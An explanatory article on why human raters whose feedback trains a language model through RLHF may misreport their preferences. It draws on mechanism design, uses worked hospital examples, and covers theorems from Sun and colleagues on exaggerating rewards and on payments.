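# Why human raters may misreport their preferences when their feedback trains a language model, and why payments may be needed

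## How raters' feedback becomes a training objective, and what is assumed about their honesty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters, compare answers, developers turn the comparisons into a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters do not always want the same thing, and when they also have to use the resulting model, some can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. Since about 2024, researchers have been analysing this problem with tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules and payments shape what people report.

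Suppose a hospital's emergency and oncology departments share one fine-tuned model because separate models would cost too much. The emergency physicians want short answers that open with what to do, while the oncologists want long answers that set out the options and how uncertain each is. Each department still sees some value in the other's preferred style. The hospital asks both how much they value each style, adds up the numbers and trains the model on the total. An emergency physician can see that rating long answers as worthless, rather than second best, would pull the model towards short ones. The oncologists can likewise underrate short answers, and if both do this, the hospital trains on numbers that misstate both departments' preferences.

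In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from parties that share core values but differ in focus, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city with different specialities. They call each party a group, meaning a set of people who share one preference over answers and report it together. A misreport is a report that differs from a rater's or group's real preference and is meant to influence the model.

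### From pairs of answers to a fine-tuned model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first need a model that can follow instructions, because a raw pretrained model only continues text. For example, given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name and then continues with fragments of web page text.

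In the second step, developers collect preferences and fit a score to them. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, often on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain A or B before training, so on any single pair, a rater with a strong preference and one with a slight preference produce the same data. The procedure predates ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made RLHF widely known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a description of one or two sentences, then had them compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted a second or two, and the contractors spent three to five seconds on each pair.

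From these labels developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a number standing for how much someone likes it. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that the rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

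The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points is an estimate of how often one beats the other.

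To fit the formula to the labels they collected, developers choose the rewards that make those labels most probable (maximum likelihood). This means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_{chosen}-r_{rejected})$ averaged over the labelled pairs. If an emergency physician picks the short answer in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting reward gap between short and long is about 1.

In the last step developers train the model to earn high reward without straying far from where it began. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the objective in a form that, for a single prompt, reads

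$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{init}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under training, seen as a set of probabilities over answers $y$, and $\pi_{init}$ is the initial model. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they part. This penalty is the regularisation, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and training without a penalty tends to find odd answers to which the estimate happens to give high marks. The objective has an exact solution:

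$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{init}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}.$$

So each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a given difference in reward matters more when $\lambda$ is smaller. Suppose the initial model writes short and long answers equally often, and short answers get a reward 1 higher than long ones. The trained model then writes short answers 73% of the time if $\lambda = 1$ and 88% of the time if $\lambda = 0.5$.

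When several groups send labels, developers can pool the labels and fit one reward model, or fit one model per group and combine the results. Either way, a training rule turns everyone's reports and an initial model into the fine-tuned model. Rawat observes that pooling is less neutral than it looks, because fitting a single score to the labels of people who disagree applies an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose that rule on purpose.

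RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on mathematics and similar tasks where a program can check the answer, so nobody's taste affects the result. AI systems do some of the preference labelling too, though how much they do for the latest models is not public. Lambert says the preference stage largely handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify. These are also the matters on which two sensible departments may never agree.

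### The assumption that labels are honest

In the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a latent strength, and a label is, in Lambert's words, "a noisy reflection" of it. Anyone who fits the model to labels therefore assumes that the rater has a real reward for each answer and that the label is a random draw governed by that reward. Under this assumption, a rater who picks the long answer on Monday and the short one on Tuesday is producing noise, and two raters who regularly disagree either are producing more noise or have different tastes. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for a rater who picks the short answer because of how that choice will affect the language model.

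Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters departing from the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, since people keep making mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This is a sensible correction for error, but it doesn't address deliberate misreporting. It was probably enough for contractors comparing clips of a simulated robot, since it is hard to see what they would have gained by training the robot to move some other way.

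According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), earlier work on raters with diverse preferences also assumes truthful feedback, even in papers that borrow their aggregation rules from voting theory. The assumption is much harder to defend when raters' preferences conflict. The paper models a truthful rater's labels as draws from the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's true reward function, and a strategic rater's labels as draws from the same formula with a different reward function that the rater chooses. The pairs being compared stay fixed, and the rater misreports by changing the label probabilities rather than by flipping particular labels afterward. This definition distinguishes manipulation from correcting accidental mistakes.

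Under this definition, a misreport looks exactly like an honest report from somebody else. Suppose the emergency department's true gap is 1 in favour of short answers and the oncology department's is 1 in favour of long ones. If both label honestly, the short answer wins 73 of the first department's 100 comparisons and 27 of the second's. That makes 100 out of 200, so the fitted gap is zero, and a model that started out writing short and long answers equally often continues to do so. If the emergency physicians instead pick the short answer 95 times, the total rises to 122 out of 200 and the fitted gap to about 0.45. The model then writes short answers 61% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, and 90% of the time with a weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$. Nobody at the hospital could find the manipulation by inspecting the labels, because a department with a true gap of 3 would have sent the same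 ones.

Labelling can also fail when raters are honest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, so it did not average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem for the Bradley-Terry reading of labels, and arguably a more common one than manipulation, but it calls for different remedies because these raters have no settled preference to report. Better questions or more careful labelling will not make a strategic rater reveal a preference they are deliberately withholding.

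### What raters are for, and what honesty then means

The instruction "report your real preference" leaves unclear whose preference the developers want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, and what counts as an honest label depends on the role.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft threshold. An honest label here is a sincere guess at what the designer would pick, so a rater who sincerely reports their own taste is doing the job incorrectly. The designers can catch this by including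 pairs they have already judged, and they lose nothing by overruling the rater.

Under the evidence model, raters help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this model, since the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement. A rater is honest if their label matches what they believe. If the question is factual, an expert can check the answer, and agreement among independent raters is some evidence that it is correct.

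Under the authority model, raters have a right to settle the matter, and an honest label is the rater's own preference. Coyne compares raters to a "mini-legislature", a random and representative body whose decisions give developers a reason to act even where the developers would have decided otherwise. One of his examples is jury learning, in which whoever runs the system chooses whose labels count and in what proportion. He recommends this model for questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

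The incentive problem is most severe under the authority model. Bad labels are usually detected with test items that have known answers and with measures of agreement between raters. Coyne advises against both when raters hold authority, because there is no known answer to test against and a representative body ought to disagree. Designers therefore have good reasons to give up these checks, but lose tools that might have exposed misreports. They also choose raters because those raters have a stake in the outcome. The problem is nearly as severe when raters provide evidence about the preferences of their own community, because there too only the rater knows their own view.

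Strategic reporting under the authority model is hardly misconduct. Legislators often vote tactically, and department heads routinely overstate their case in budget meetings. The harm comes when developers put strategic reports into a formula as if they measured what raters actually prefer. The two hospital departments are in this position. They are not a random sample of a population, but they will use the model and share its cost, and no third party is in a position to say that they value long answers more than they report.

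Real projects seldom specify which model they are using. Coyne cites an InstructGPT instruction that told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose judgment to use. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own. Without knowing which preferences the raters followed, a developer does not know what an honest label from them would have been.

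### The game in one table

With some vocabulary from game theory, we can say exactly when honesty is a bad idea for a rater. Suppose the hospital skips the pairs and asks each department what percentage of answers should be long, then trains the model to the average of their replies. The emergency department wants 30 and the oncology department wants 70. To find a department's value for a model, take the squared distance between the model's percentage and the department's ideal, divide it by 25, and subtract the result from 100. Small departures from the ideal therefore lower the value only slightly, while large ones lower it a lot. Each department considers two reports, the truth and the extreme on its own side, which is 0 for emergency and 100 for oncology. The emergency department's value comes first in each cell of the table.

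| | Oncology reports 70 (true) | Oncology reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency reports 30 (true) | 84, 84 (model at 50) | 51, 99 (model at 65) |
| Emergency reports 0 | 99, 51 (model at 35) | 84, 84 (model at 50) |

A department's best reply is the report that gives it the most value, taking the other department's report as fixed. If the oncologists report 70, the emergency department's best reply is 0, which gives it 99 instead of the 84 it would get by reporting truthfully. If the oncologists report 100, its best reply is still 0, which gives it 84 instead of 51. A report is dominant if it is a best reply to everything the others might report, as 0 is here. A report is dominated if some other single report gives more value whatever the others report, as the truth is in this table. When only one department exaggerates, the sum of their values falls from 168 to 150. When both do, the exaggerations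 cancel, but only because the numbers are symmetric.

If the departments can report anything from 0 to 100, honesty is no longer dominated, because no single report beats it in every case. For example, if the oncologists reported 20, an honest 30 from the emergency department would put the model at 25, worth 99 to that department, while a report of 0 would put it at 10, worth only 84. Honesty is still a poor reply to what the oncologists are likely to report. But when honesty is dominated, a rater can misreport profitably without knowing anything about the others' reports, whereas here the rater needs some idea of them and can overshoot.

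Sun and colleagues compare the incentive in their model to the facility location problem. In that problem, people say where they live, a planner places one shared facility, and residents gain by claiming to live further out than they do.

A training rule is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if reporting truthfully is at least as good for each rater as any other report, whatever the other raters report. Averaging is not strategyproof. If a hospital ignored all reports and fixed the model at 50, its rule would be strategyproof but useless.

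Money enters through quasi-linear utility, which is a department's value for the model minus what it pays. This assumes that value and money share a scale. Suppose the hospital charges 20 points' worth of money for any report of 0 or 100. If the oncology department is honest, the emergency department now gets 99 − 20 = 79 from exaggerating, less than the 84 it gets from honesty. If oncology exaggerates, the emergency department still does better by exaggerating too, which gets it 64 rather than 51. A fee above 33 would deter exaggeration in both cases, but a department that truthfully wanted no long answers would also have to pay it. A flat fine on extreme reports therefore works poorly, and a charge that makes honesty the dominant strategy must also depend on what the other groups report.

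### When misreporting can pay

For a misreport to be worth anything to a rater, three things have to hold together.

1. The rater cares which model comes out. Kleine Buening and colleagues build this in by assuming that raters want to influence the final model and have no interest in the estimated reward for its own sake. Sun and colleagues treat the opposite case, a group that puts the same value on every answer: all models are equally good to it, so it can do no better than tell the truth.

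2. The report moves the model, and the rater has some notion of which way. A hospital that ignores reports gives nobody a reason to shade them, and one label among hundreds of thousands gives very little. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting and allocation rules, dates strategic behaviour from the point at which annotators understand the aggregation rule. Two departments with half the weight each would not need long to work it out.

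3. Interests differ, in the sense that honest reports would produce some model other than the one the rater wants. Usually this is because other people want something else. Strictly, the regularisation is enough by itself. If both departments preferred short answers by a gap of 1, then at $\lambda = 1$ an initially even model would end up writing them 73% of the time. Both departments would like more than that if they care only about the reward and not about staying near the initial model, so both would have a reason to overstate.

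Whether paid raters meet the first two conditions is an empirical question, and the answer is unclear for ordinary contract workers. Groups that commission a shared model meet both conditions almost by definition.

The conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Sun and colleagues prove that when raters report numerical rewards and the developer adds them up, a rater can benefit from exaggerating in nearly every case. When raters compare answers instead, whether they can benefit depends on how much room their honest choices leave for exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if raters always choose the same side of a given pair, and can manipulate only which side that is, RLHF converges to voting by issues, a strategyproof rule that settles each question by its own vote. In the earlier example, the emergency physicians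 moved the model by picking the short answer 95 times out of 100 instead of 73. They could not have done this if they had honestly been picking it every time.

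## Why exaggeration pays when reported rewards are added up

Groups that report numerical rewards can usually exaggerate them, and the provider gives exaggerated numbers the same weight as honest ones when it adds them up. Sun and colleagues use a model they call the RLHF Game to work out what a group can gain by exaggerating.

### The game

A provider fine-tunes one model for $n$ groups. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members who share a reward model $r_i$, and nobody outside the group knows either. To each member, a finished model $\pi$ is worth the average reward of the answers it writes,

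$$v_i(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r_i(x),$$

where $x$ runs over all possible answers. The analysis takes one prompt at a time and supposes that training can produce any set of probabilities over answers, which real training only approximates.

The provider first announces the training rule and any payments. Each group then reports a reward model and a size, either of which may be false. The provider trains the model $\pi$ on these reports, and group $i$ receives $w_i v_i(\pi)$ minus its payment. Without payments, as in most work on combining reward models, a group cares only about the trained model's value to it.

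Reported rewards must follow a fixed scale, or a group could state its rewards in millions. They can't be negative, and either the highest must be 1 or all of them must add up to 1. Reported group sizes must be whole numbers up to a publicly known maximum, since a group of 10 that claims 20 members has the same influence as one that doubles all its rewards. Sun and colleagues set aside overstated sizes and ask what a group can gain by misreporting only its rewards.

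The provider picks the model with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i v_i(\pi) - D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{init}),$$

calculated from the reported sizes and rewards. This is the welfare-maximising training rule, which Sun and colleagues call SW-Max. The penalty $D_f$ takes the ratio $\pi(x)/\pi_{init}(x)$ for each answer, applies a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and averages the results over the initial model. Choosing $f(z) = \lambda z\log z$ gives the KL penalty, with strength $\lambda$, and other choices of $f$ give other penalties.

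The penalty appears in the provider's objective but not in any group's payoff. A group's payoff therefore does not fall just because the model drifts far from where it started.

With the KL penalty the best model has a simple form. At the optimum, the provider can't improve the objective by moving a little probability from one answer to another, so the quantity $\sum_i w_i \tilde r_i(x) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{init}(x)}$ must be the same for every answer, where $\tilde r_i$ is what group $i$ reports. Solving for $\pi$ gives

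$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{init}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\tilde r_i(x)\Big).$$

This is the solution for a single reward model, with the sum of the reported rewards in place of the single reward. If a group of size $w$ raises its reported reward for one answer by $\delta$, it multiplies that answer's weight by $e^{w\delta/\lambda}$ before the provider rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For a group of size 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, raising the report by 1 multiplies the weight by $e^5$, or about 148.

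### Two departments and three answers

Suppose the hospital's model can give three answers. A is short, B opens with what to do and then sets out the main options, and C is long. The initial model gives each answer a third of the time, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and both departments count as size 1. The emergency department prefers A and the oncology department prefers C, but both like B fairly well. In the order A, B, C, their true rewards are (1, 0.7, 0.2) for emergency and (0.2, 0.7, 1) for oncology.

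If both departments report honestly, the sums are (1.2, 1.4, 1.2). Dividing by 0.2 gives exponents of 6, 7 and 6. Only the differences between the exponents matter, so the weights are 1, $e$ and 1. The model therefore writes B with probability $e/(2+e) = 0.576$ and each of the others with probability 0.212. Each department's expected reward is 0.658.

Suppose the emergency department instead reports (1, 0, 0), as if only a short answer had any value. The sums become (1.2, 0.7, 1), the exponents 6, 3.5 and 5, and the weights 1, 0.082 and 0.368. A now appears 69% of the time. The emergency department's value, measured with its true rewards, rises to 0.780, while the oncology department's falls to 0.431.

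| Reports | A | B | C | Emergency's value | Oncology's value | Regularised welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 1.291 |
| Emergency reports (1, 0, 0), oncology honest | 0.690 | 0.057 | 0.254 | 0.780 | 0.431 | 1.145 |
| Emergency reports (1, 0, 0), oncology (0, 0, 1) | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.124 |

The last column shows regularised welfare, which is the sum of the two true values minus the penalty. Honest reports maximise it because the provider is then optimising the true values.

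If each department can send only its honest report or its polarised one, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Polarising raises what the emergency department gets from 0.658 to 0.780 if the oncologists are honest, and from 0.431 to 0.600 if they polarise. It should therefore polarise either way, and by symmetry so should the oncologists. Both then get 0.600 instead of the 0.658 they would get if both were honest, and the answer that both found acceptable practically disappears.

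The emergency department gained 0.122 by misreporting, and the oncologists lost 0.226 as a result. Nothing in the training rule makes the department take that loss into account.

### Why honesty loses when the lowest reward is above zero

One part of the example does not depend on the numbers chosen. In Theorem 4.2, Sun and colleagues prove that telling the truth is strictly dominated for any group that is not indifferent between all answers and whose lowest reward is above zero. This means that some misreport gives the group strictly more than the truth does, whatever the other groups report.

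The misreport is to understate the worst answer. With the KL penalty, a short calculation shows why it works. Suppose the group gives its worst answer a true reward of $m > 0$, and suppose that an honest report would lead to a model that writes this answer with probability $p$ and is worth $v$ to the group. If the group reports 0 instead of $m$, the answer's weight shrinks by a factor $k = e^{-wm/\lambda}$. That removes a share $q = p(1-k)$ of the total weight, and what remains is scaled up to fill the gap. The group's gain is

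$$v' - v = \frac{q\,(v-m)}{1-q}.$$

A model that writes every answer some of the time is worth more to the group than the answer the group likes least, so $v - m$ and the gain are both positive. The other groups' reports affect $p$ and $v$, and therefore the size of the gain, but they can't turn it into a loss.

For the emergency department, this means reporting C as 0 rather than 0.2 and leaving the other two numbers unchanged. Its value rises from 0.658 to 0.728 against honest oncologists, and from 0.431 to 0.610 against polarised ones.

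The argument carries over to other penalties if $f'$, the slope of $f$, keeps rising. At the optimum, the summed reports for an answer minus $f'(\pi(x)/\pi_{init}(x))$ must equal the same constant for every answer. Suppose the group lowers its report for its worst answer and that answer's probability does not fall. Then the constant must fall, which makes every other answer more likely, and the probabilities add up to more than 1. This is impossible, so the worst answer becomes less likely. The other answers must take up the lost probability, so the constant falls and each of them becomes more likely. Probability therefore moves from the worst answer to answers that the group likes at least as much, some of them strictly more.

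This version works when the highest reward must be 1. When the rewards must sum to 1, the group can't lower one reward without raising another, so it shifts a little reward from its worst answer to its best. The best answer becomes more likely and the worst less likely, while the probabilities of the other answers all move in the same direction. The group is better off either way, because any probability the other answers lose goes to the best answer, and any they gain comes from the worst.

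The emergency physicians could work this out without knowing anything about oncology. They only have to notice that their honest report goes no lower than 0.2 on a scale that goes down to 0. But the theorem does not establish which misreport is best. The next table gives the emergency department's true value for four reports of its own and three from oncology.

| Emergency reports | Oncology reports (0.2, 0.7, 1), the truth | Oncology reports (0, 0, 1) | Oncology reports (0, 1, 1) |
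|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7, 0.2), the truth | 0.658 | 0.431 | 0.671 |
| (1, 0.7, 0) | 0.728 | 0.610 | 0.694 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.780 | 0.600 | 0.633 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.709 | 0.633 | 0.699 |

Lowering only C necessarily does better than reporting the truth in every column. Reporting (1, 0, 0) is the best reply to honest oncologists, but it does worse than the truth when they report (0, 1, 1). The two misreports differ in how the department treats B, and no rule for B works against every opponent.

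### Which middling answers to talk up or down

B is worth 0.7 to the emergency physicians. Whether they want more of it depends on what it replaces. More B makes things worse for them if the model mostly writes A, and better if it mostly writes C.

The KL formula makes this exact. Raising the report for an answer $z$ by a small amount raises its weight, takes probability from all answers in proportion, and gives it to $z$. The group's value changes at the rate

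$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \tilde r(z)} = \frac{w}{\lambda}\,\pi(z)\,\big(r(z) - v\big).$$

So a group should overstate its reward for an answer that it likes more than the model's average output and understate its reward for one that it likes less. With the KL penalty, the same direction is right for changes of any size, provided the group changes only one reported reward. If it changes several, $v$ changes too, and the right direction can reverse.

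In the example, the best direction in which to misreport B flips. With honest reports, the model is worth 0.658 to the emergency department. B, at 0.7, is above that average, so raising its report to 1 would increase the model's value to the department to 0.686, while lowering it to 0 alone would reduce that value to 0.604. Once the department has reported C as 0, the model is worth 0.728 to it. B is now below average, and reporting it as 0 too raises the value to 0.780.

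Theorem B.2, the detailed version of Theorem 4.3, rests on the general form of this comparison. It deals with groups whose lowest reward is already zero, who therefore have no room left to understate their worst answer. For each answer, Sun and colleagues define

$$t(z) = \sum_x \frac{\big(r(z)-r(x)\big)\,\pi_{init}(x)}{f''\big(\pi(x)/\pi_{init}(x)\big)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model trained on the group's honest report together with the others' given reports. The second derivative $f''$ measures how stiffly the penalty resists a further change in the probability of $x$. For KL, $f''(z)=\lambda/z$, so the fraction $\pi_{init}(x)/f''$ becomes $\pi(x)/\lambda$, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

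$$t(z) = \frac{r(z)-v}{\lambda}.$$

When the highest reward must be 1, the theorem is that truthful reporting is not the group's best response if some answer has a true reward strictly between 0 and 1 and $t$ is not zero there. The group gains by slightly raising the reward it reports for that answer if $t$ is positive, and by slightly lowering it if $t$ is negative. With the KL penalty, $t$ is zero only when the answer's reward exactly equals the value of the trained model, which would be a coincidence. This supports Sun and colleagues' claim that the theorem's condition is very likely to hold.

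When rewards must sum to 1, any points the group takes from one answer must go to another. If $t$ is negative for a middling answer, the group moves points from that answer to its favourite. If $t$ is positive for an answer, the group has to take the points it adds from another answer that it likes no better than the first but still values above zero. The penalty must also meet a further condition, which for KL is that the model writes the answer receiving the points more often than the answer losing them. For example, under KL a group that likes two answers equally and no others does better by giving more of its points to the likelier one than by splitting them evenly.

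The shorter Theorem 4.3 leaves out a condition it needs, that some reward lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a department truly values A at 1 and everything else at 0. With the KL penalty and a maximum of 1, honesty is its best report whatever the others do, because it could gain only by raising a number that is already 1 or lowering one that is already 0. Yet its $t$ is positive for A and negative for the rest, so Theorem 4.3 wrongly implies that it could gain by misreporting.

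### Not the best reply, but not dominated either

Theorem B.2 is weaker than Theorem 4.2 because it takes the other groups' reports as given. Suppose the emergency physicians find long answers worthless, so that their true rewards are (1, 0.7, 0), and everything else stays as before.

| Emergency reports | Oncology reports (0.2, 0.7, 1) | Oncology reports (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7, 0), the truth | 0.710 | 0.520 |
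| (1, 0, 0) | 0.729 | 0.501 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.703 | 0.567 |

The physicians can do better than reporting honestly by understating their reward for B when the oncologists are honest and overstating it when the oncologists' reports are polarised.

No other single report beats honesty in both columns either. Lowering A below 1 or raising C above 0 always hurts this department, because A is the best thing the model can write and C the worst. That leaves B, where any number above 0.7 does worse than the truth in the first column and any number below 0.7 does worse in the second. So honesty isn't dominated here, although it is not the best reply to either report.

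The physicians therefore have to guess whether the finished model will be better or worse than B by their own standards, and if they guess wrong, misreporting leaves them worse off. Two departments that have worked in the same building for years can probably guess correctly, but groups that sign up to an online service and never meet may not be able to.

The form of the penalty matters too. Sun and colleagues also allow the $\chi^2$ penalty, $f(z) = \lambda(z-1)^2$. Its second derivative is the constant $2\lambda$, so that

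$$t(z) = \frac{r(z) - v_{init}}{2\lambda},$$

where $v_{init}$ is what the initial model is worth to the group. The other groups' reports have dropped out. The group should inflate any answer that it likes more than the average output of the initial model, which it can sample for itself before reporting anything. As long as $\lambda$ is large enough to keep every answer in play, the response is linear and the same misreport works against everybody. For physicians with rewards (1, 0.7, 0), the initial model is worth 0.567, B is above that, and overstating B pays whatever the oncologists report. Under this penalty, then, honesty is strictly dominated even with a lowest reward of zero.

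### What happens when both departments can send any report

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each department could choose between only two reports. The result is different if they can report any rewards they like and the true rewards are again (1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7, 1). The emergency department will always put A at 1 and C at 0, and the oncologists will do the reverse. A and C then have the same total, and a model that wrote each of them half the time would be worth 0.6 to both departments, while B is worth 0.7 to both. So each department wants more B and reports it as 1.

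When the departments report (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the model writes B 98.7% of the time and each department gets 0.699, compared with 0.658 if both reported honestly. Neither can do better by changing its report alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in fixed reports.

The dilemma therefore arose because the departments could choose between only two reports. Regularised welfare still falls, from 1.291 to 1.194, because the penalty is larger. How much this should concern a hospital depends on what the regularisation was for. If it was meant to guard against errors in the reward estimates or to keep some variety in the answers, the departments have undone part of that protection by both exaggerating in the same direction.

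Exaggeration does more damage when groups differ in how much they care. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely at first, and $\lambda$ is still 0.2. The first group is nearly indifferent, with rewards (1, 0.9), while the second has rewards (0, 1). If both groups report honestly, the model writes the second answer 98.9% of the time, and the first group gets 0.901 on average while the second gets 0.989. The first group's lowest reward is well above zero, so it has a dominating misreport, (1, 0). If it reports that instead, the sums are equal and the model writes each answer half the time. The first group's average then rises to 0.95, and the second's falls to 0.5.

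So one group has gained 0.049 and the other has lost 0.489. Adding up numerical rewards is supposed to let a strong preference outweigh a weak one, but an exaggerated report hides how strong the preference really is.

A provider could try to remove the incentive to exaggerate by rescaling every report so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. Sun and colleagues rescale rewards this way in their experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Groups could then no longer exaggerate the gap between their best and worst answers, and could misreport only their rewards for the answers in between. But rescaling also turns an honest report of (1, 0.9) into (1, 0), so the provider ends up with the half-and-half model even though everyone was honest.

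### Which conditions the result needs

The regularisation alone gives a group a reason to exaggerate, even when no other group disagrees with it. Suppose the emergency department commissions a model only for itself. If it honestly reports its rewards as (1, 0.7, 0.2), it gets a model worth 0.934 to it. If it reports (1, 0, 0), it gets one worth 0.993. If two departments share these true rewards, each gets 0.986 when both are honest, and one of them can still raise that to 0.999 by reporting (1, 0, 0).

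This arises partly because the groups' payoffs leave out the penalty. A department that commissions its own model presumably has some reason to want the regularisation. If a lone group's payoff included the penalty, the provider would be maximising what the group wants, and the group would do best by reporting honestly. The incentive to misreport would return if groups had conflicting interests, so leaving out the penalty affects the marginal cases but not the central one, where interests conflict.

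Normalisation has the opposite role: without it, things get worse. Suppose a group may multiply all its rewards by a number $c$ of its choosing. With the KL penalty its value changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dc} = \frac{w}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r),$$

the variance of its true rewards over the answers that the model writes. This is positive for any group that isn't indifferent, so every multiplier does better than any smaller one. If the emergency department doubles its honest numbers against honest oncologists, its value rises from 0.658 to 0.879, and at ten times it is almost 1. No best report exists, because a larger number would always be better. The same formula covers inflated group sizes, which the public maximum keeps within limits.

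Sun and colleagues also make the technical assumption that the trained model gives every answer some positive probability, whatever the groups report. They do this to exclude cases where the outcome hardly responds to the reports. The assumption always holds for KL, because the initial probabilities are positive and the exponential is never zero. For $\chi^2$, it requires a large enough $\lambda$. If it fails, a group's worst answer may already have probability zero, and the group then gains nothing by understating its reward for that answer.

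Theorem 4.2 can fail for one penalty on the paper's list, total variation, even when the assumption holds. With $f(z)=\lambda|z-1|$, moving probability from one answer to another adds a constant $2\lambda$ per unit to the penalty, so the provider moves all of an answer's probability or none of it. With two groups of size 1, the summed rewards of two answers can differ by at most 2, so when $\lambda$ is above 1 the model doesn't change. Every answer keeps its positive probability, and no misreport helps anyone. The proof infers a higher probability from a higher slope $f'$, but total variation has a constant slope on each side of $z=1$. The theorem therefore needs a penalty whose slope keeps rising, but the gap is small because developers usually use KL.

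| Condition | Effect on honest reporting |
|---|---|
| The group values all answers equally | Every report gives it the same value, so honesty is as good as anything else |
| A single group, or groups with identical rewards | Honesty can still lose, because the groups' payoffs leave out the penalty |
| Not indifferent, lowest reward above zero | Strictly dominated: understating the worst answer always helps (Theorem 4.2) |
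| Lowest reward zero, some reward strictly between 0 and 1 | With KL and a maximum of 1, almost never the best reply, but not always dominated (Theorem B.2). With $\chi^2$ and a large $\lambda$, dominated unless every such reward equals the initial model's value |
| All rewards either 0 or 1 | With KL and a maximum of 1, honesty is the best report whatever the others do |
| No fixed scale for rewards | Strictly dominated for every group that isn't indifferent, and no report is best |
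| Some answers can fall to probability zero | The guaranteed gain can shrink to nothing |

The third row matters most, but it isn't obvious how often it applies to real groups. Sun and colleagues consider a lowest reward above zero more realistic, because a group usually has at least some interest in an answer. That is plausible for three sensible answers to a medical question. However, their formal set of answers contains every string of text up to some length, and a hospital department could well value gibberish at zero. Its honest report would then already include the lowest value on the scale, and Theorem B.2 would apply.

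### "Strictly dominated" and "sub-optimal"

Sun and colleagues softened their paper's main negative claim between versions. In a 2024 abstract, they called honesty "a strictly dominated strategy" for many training rules without payments. In the version they presented at a NeurIPS workshop that same year, they called it "sub-optimal". They kept that word in the abstract they published at the main conference in 2025, but said it applied "under most circumstances".

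The second part of Theorem 4.2 supports the stronger phrase only for groups whose lowest reward is above zero. The milder phrase covers both Theorem 4.2 and Theorem B.2, because a report that isn't the best reply to the others' reports is sub-optimal even if no other report dominates it.

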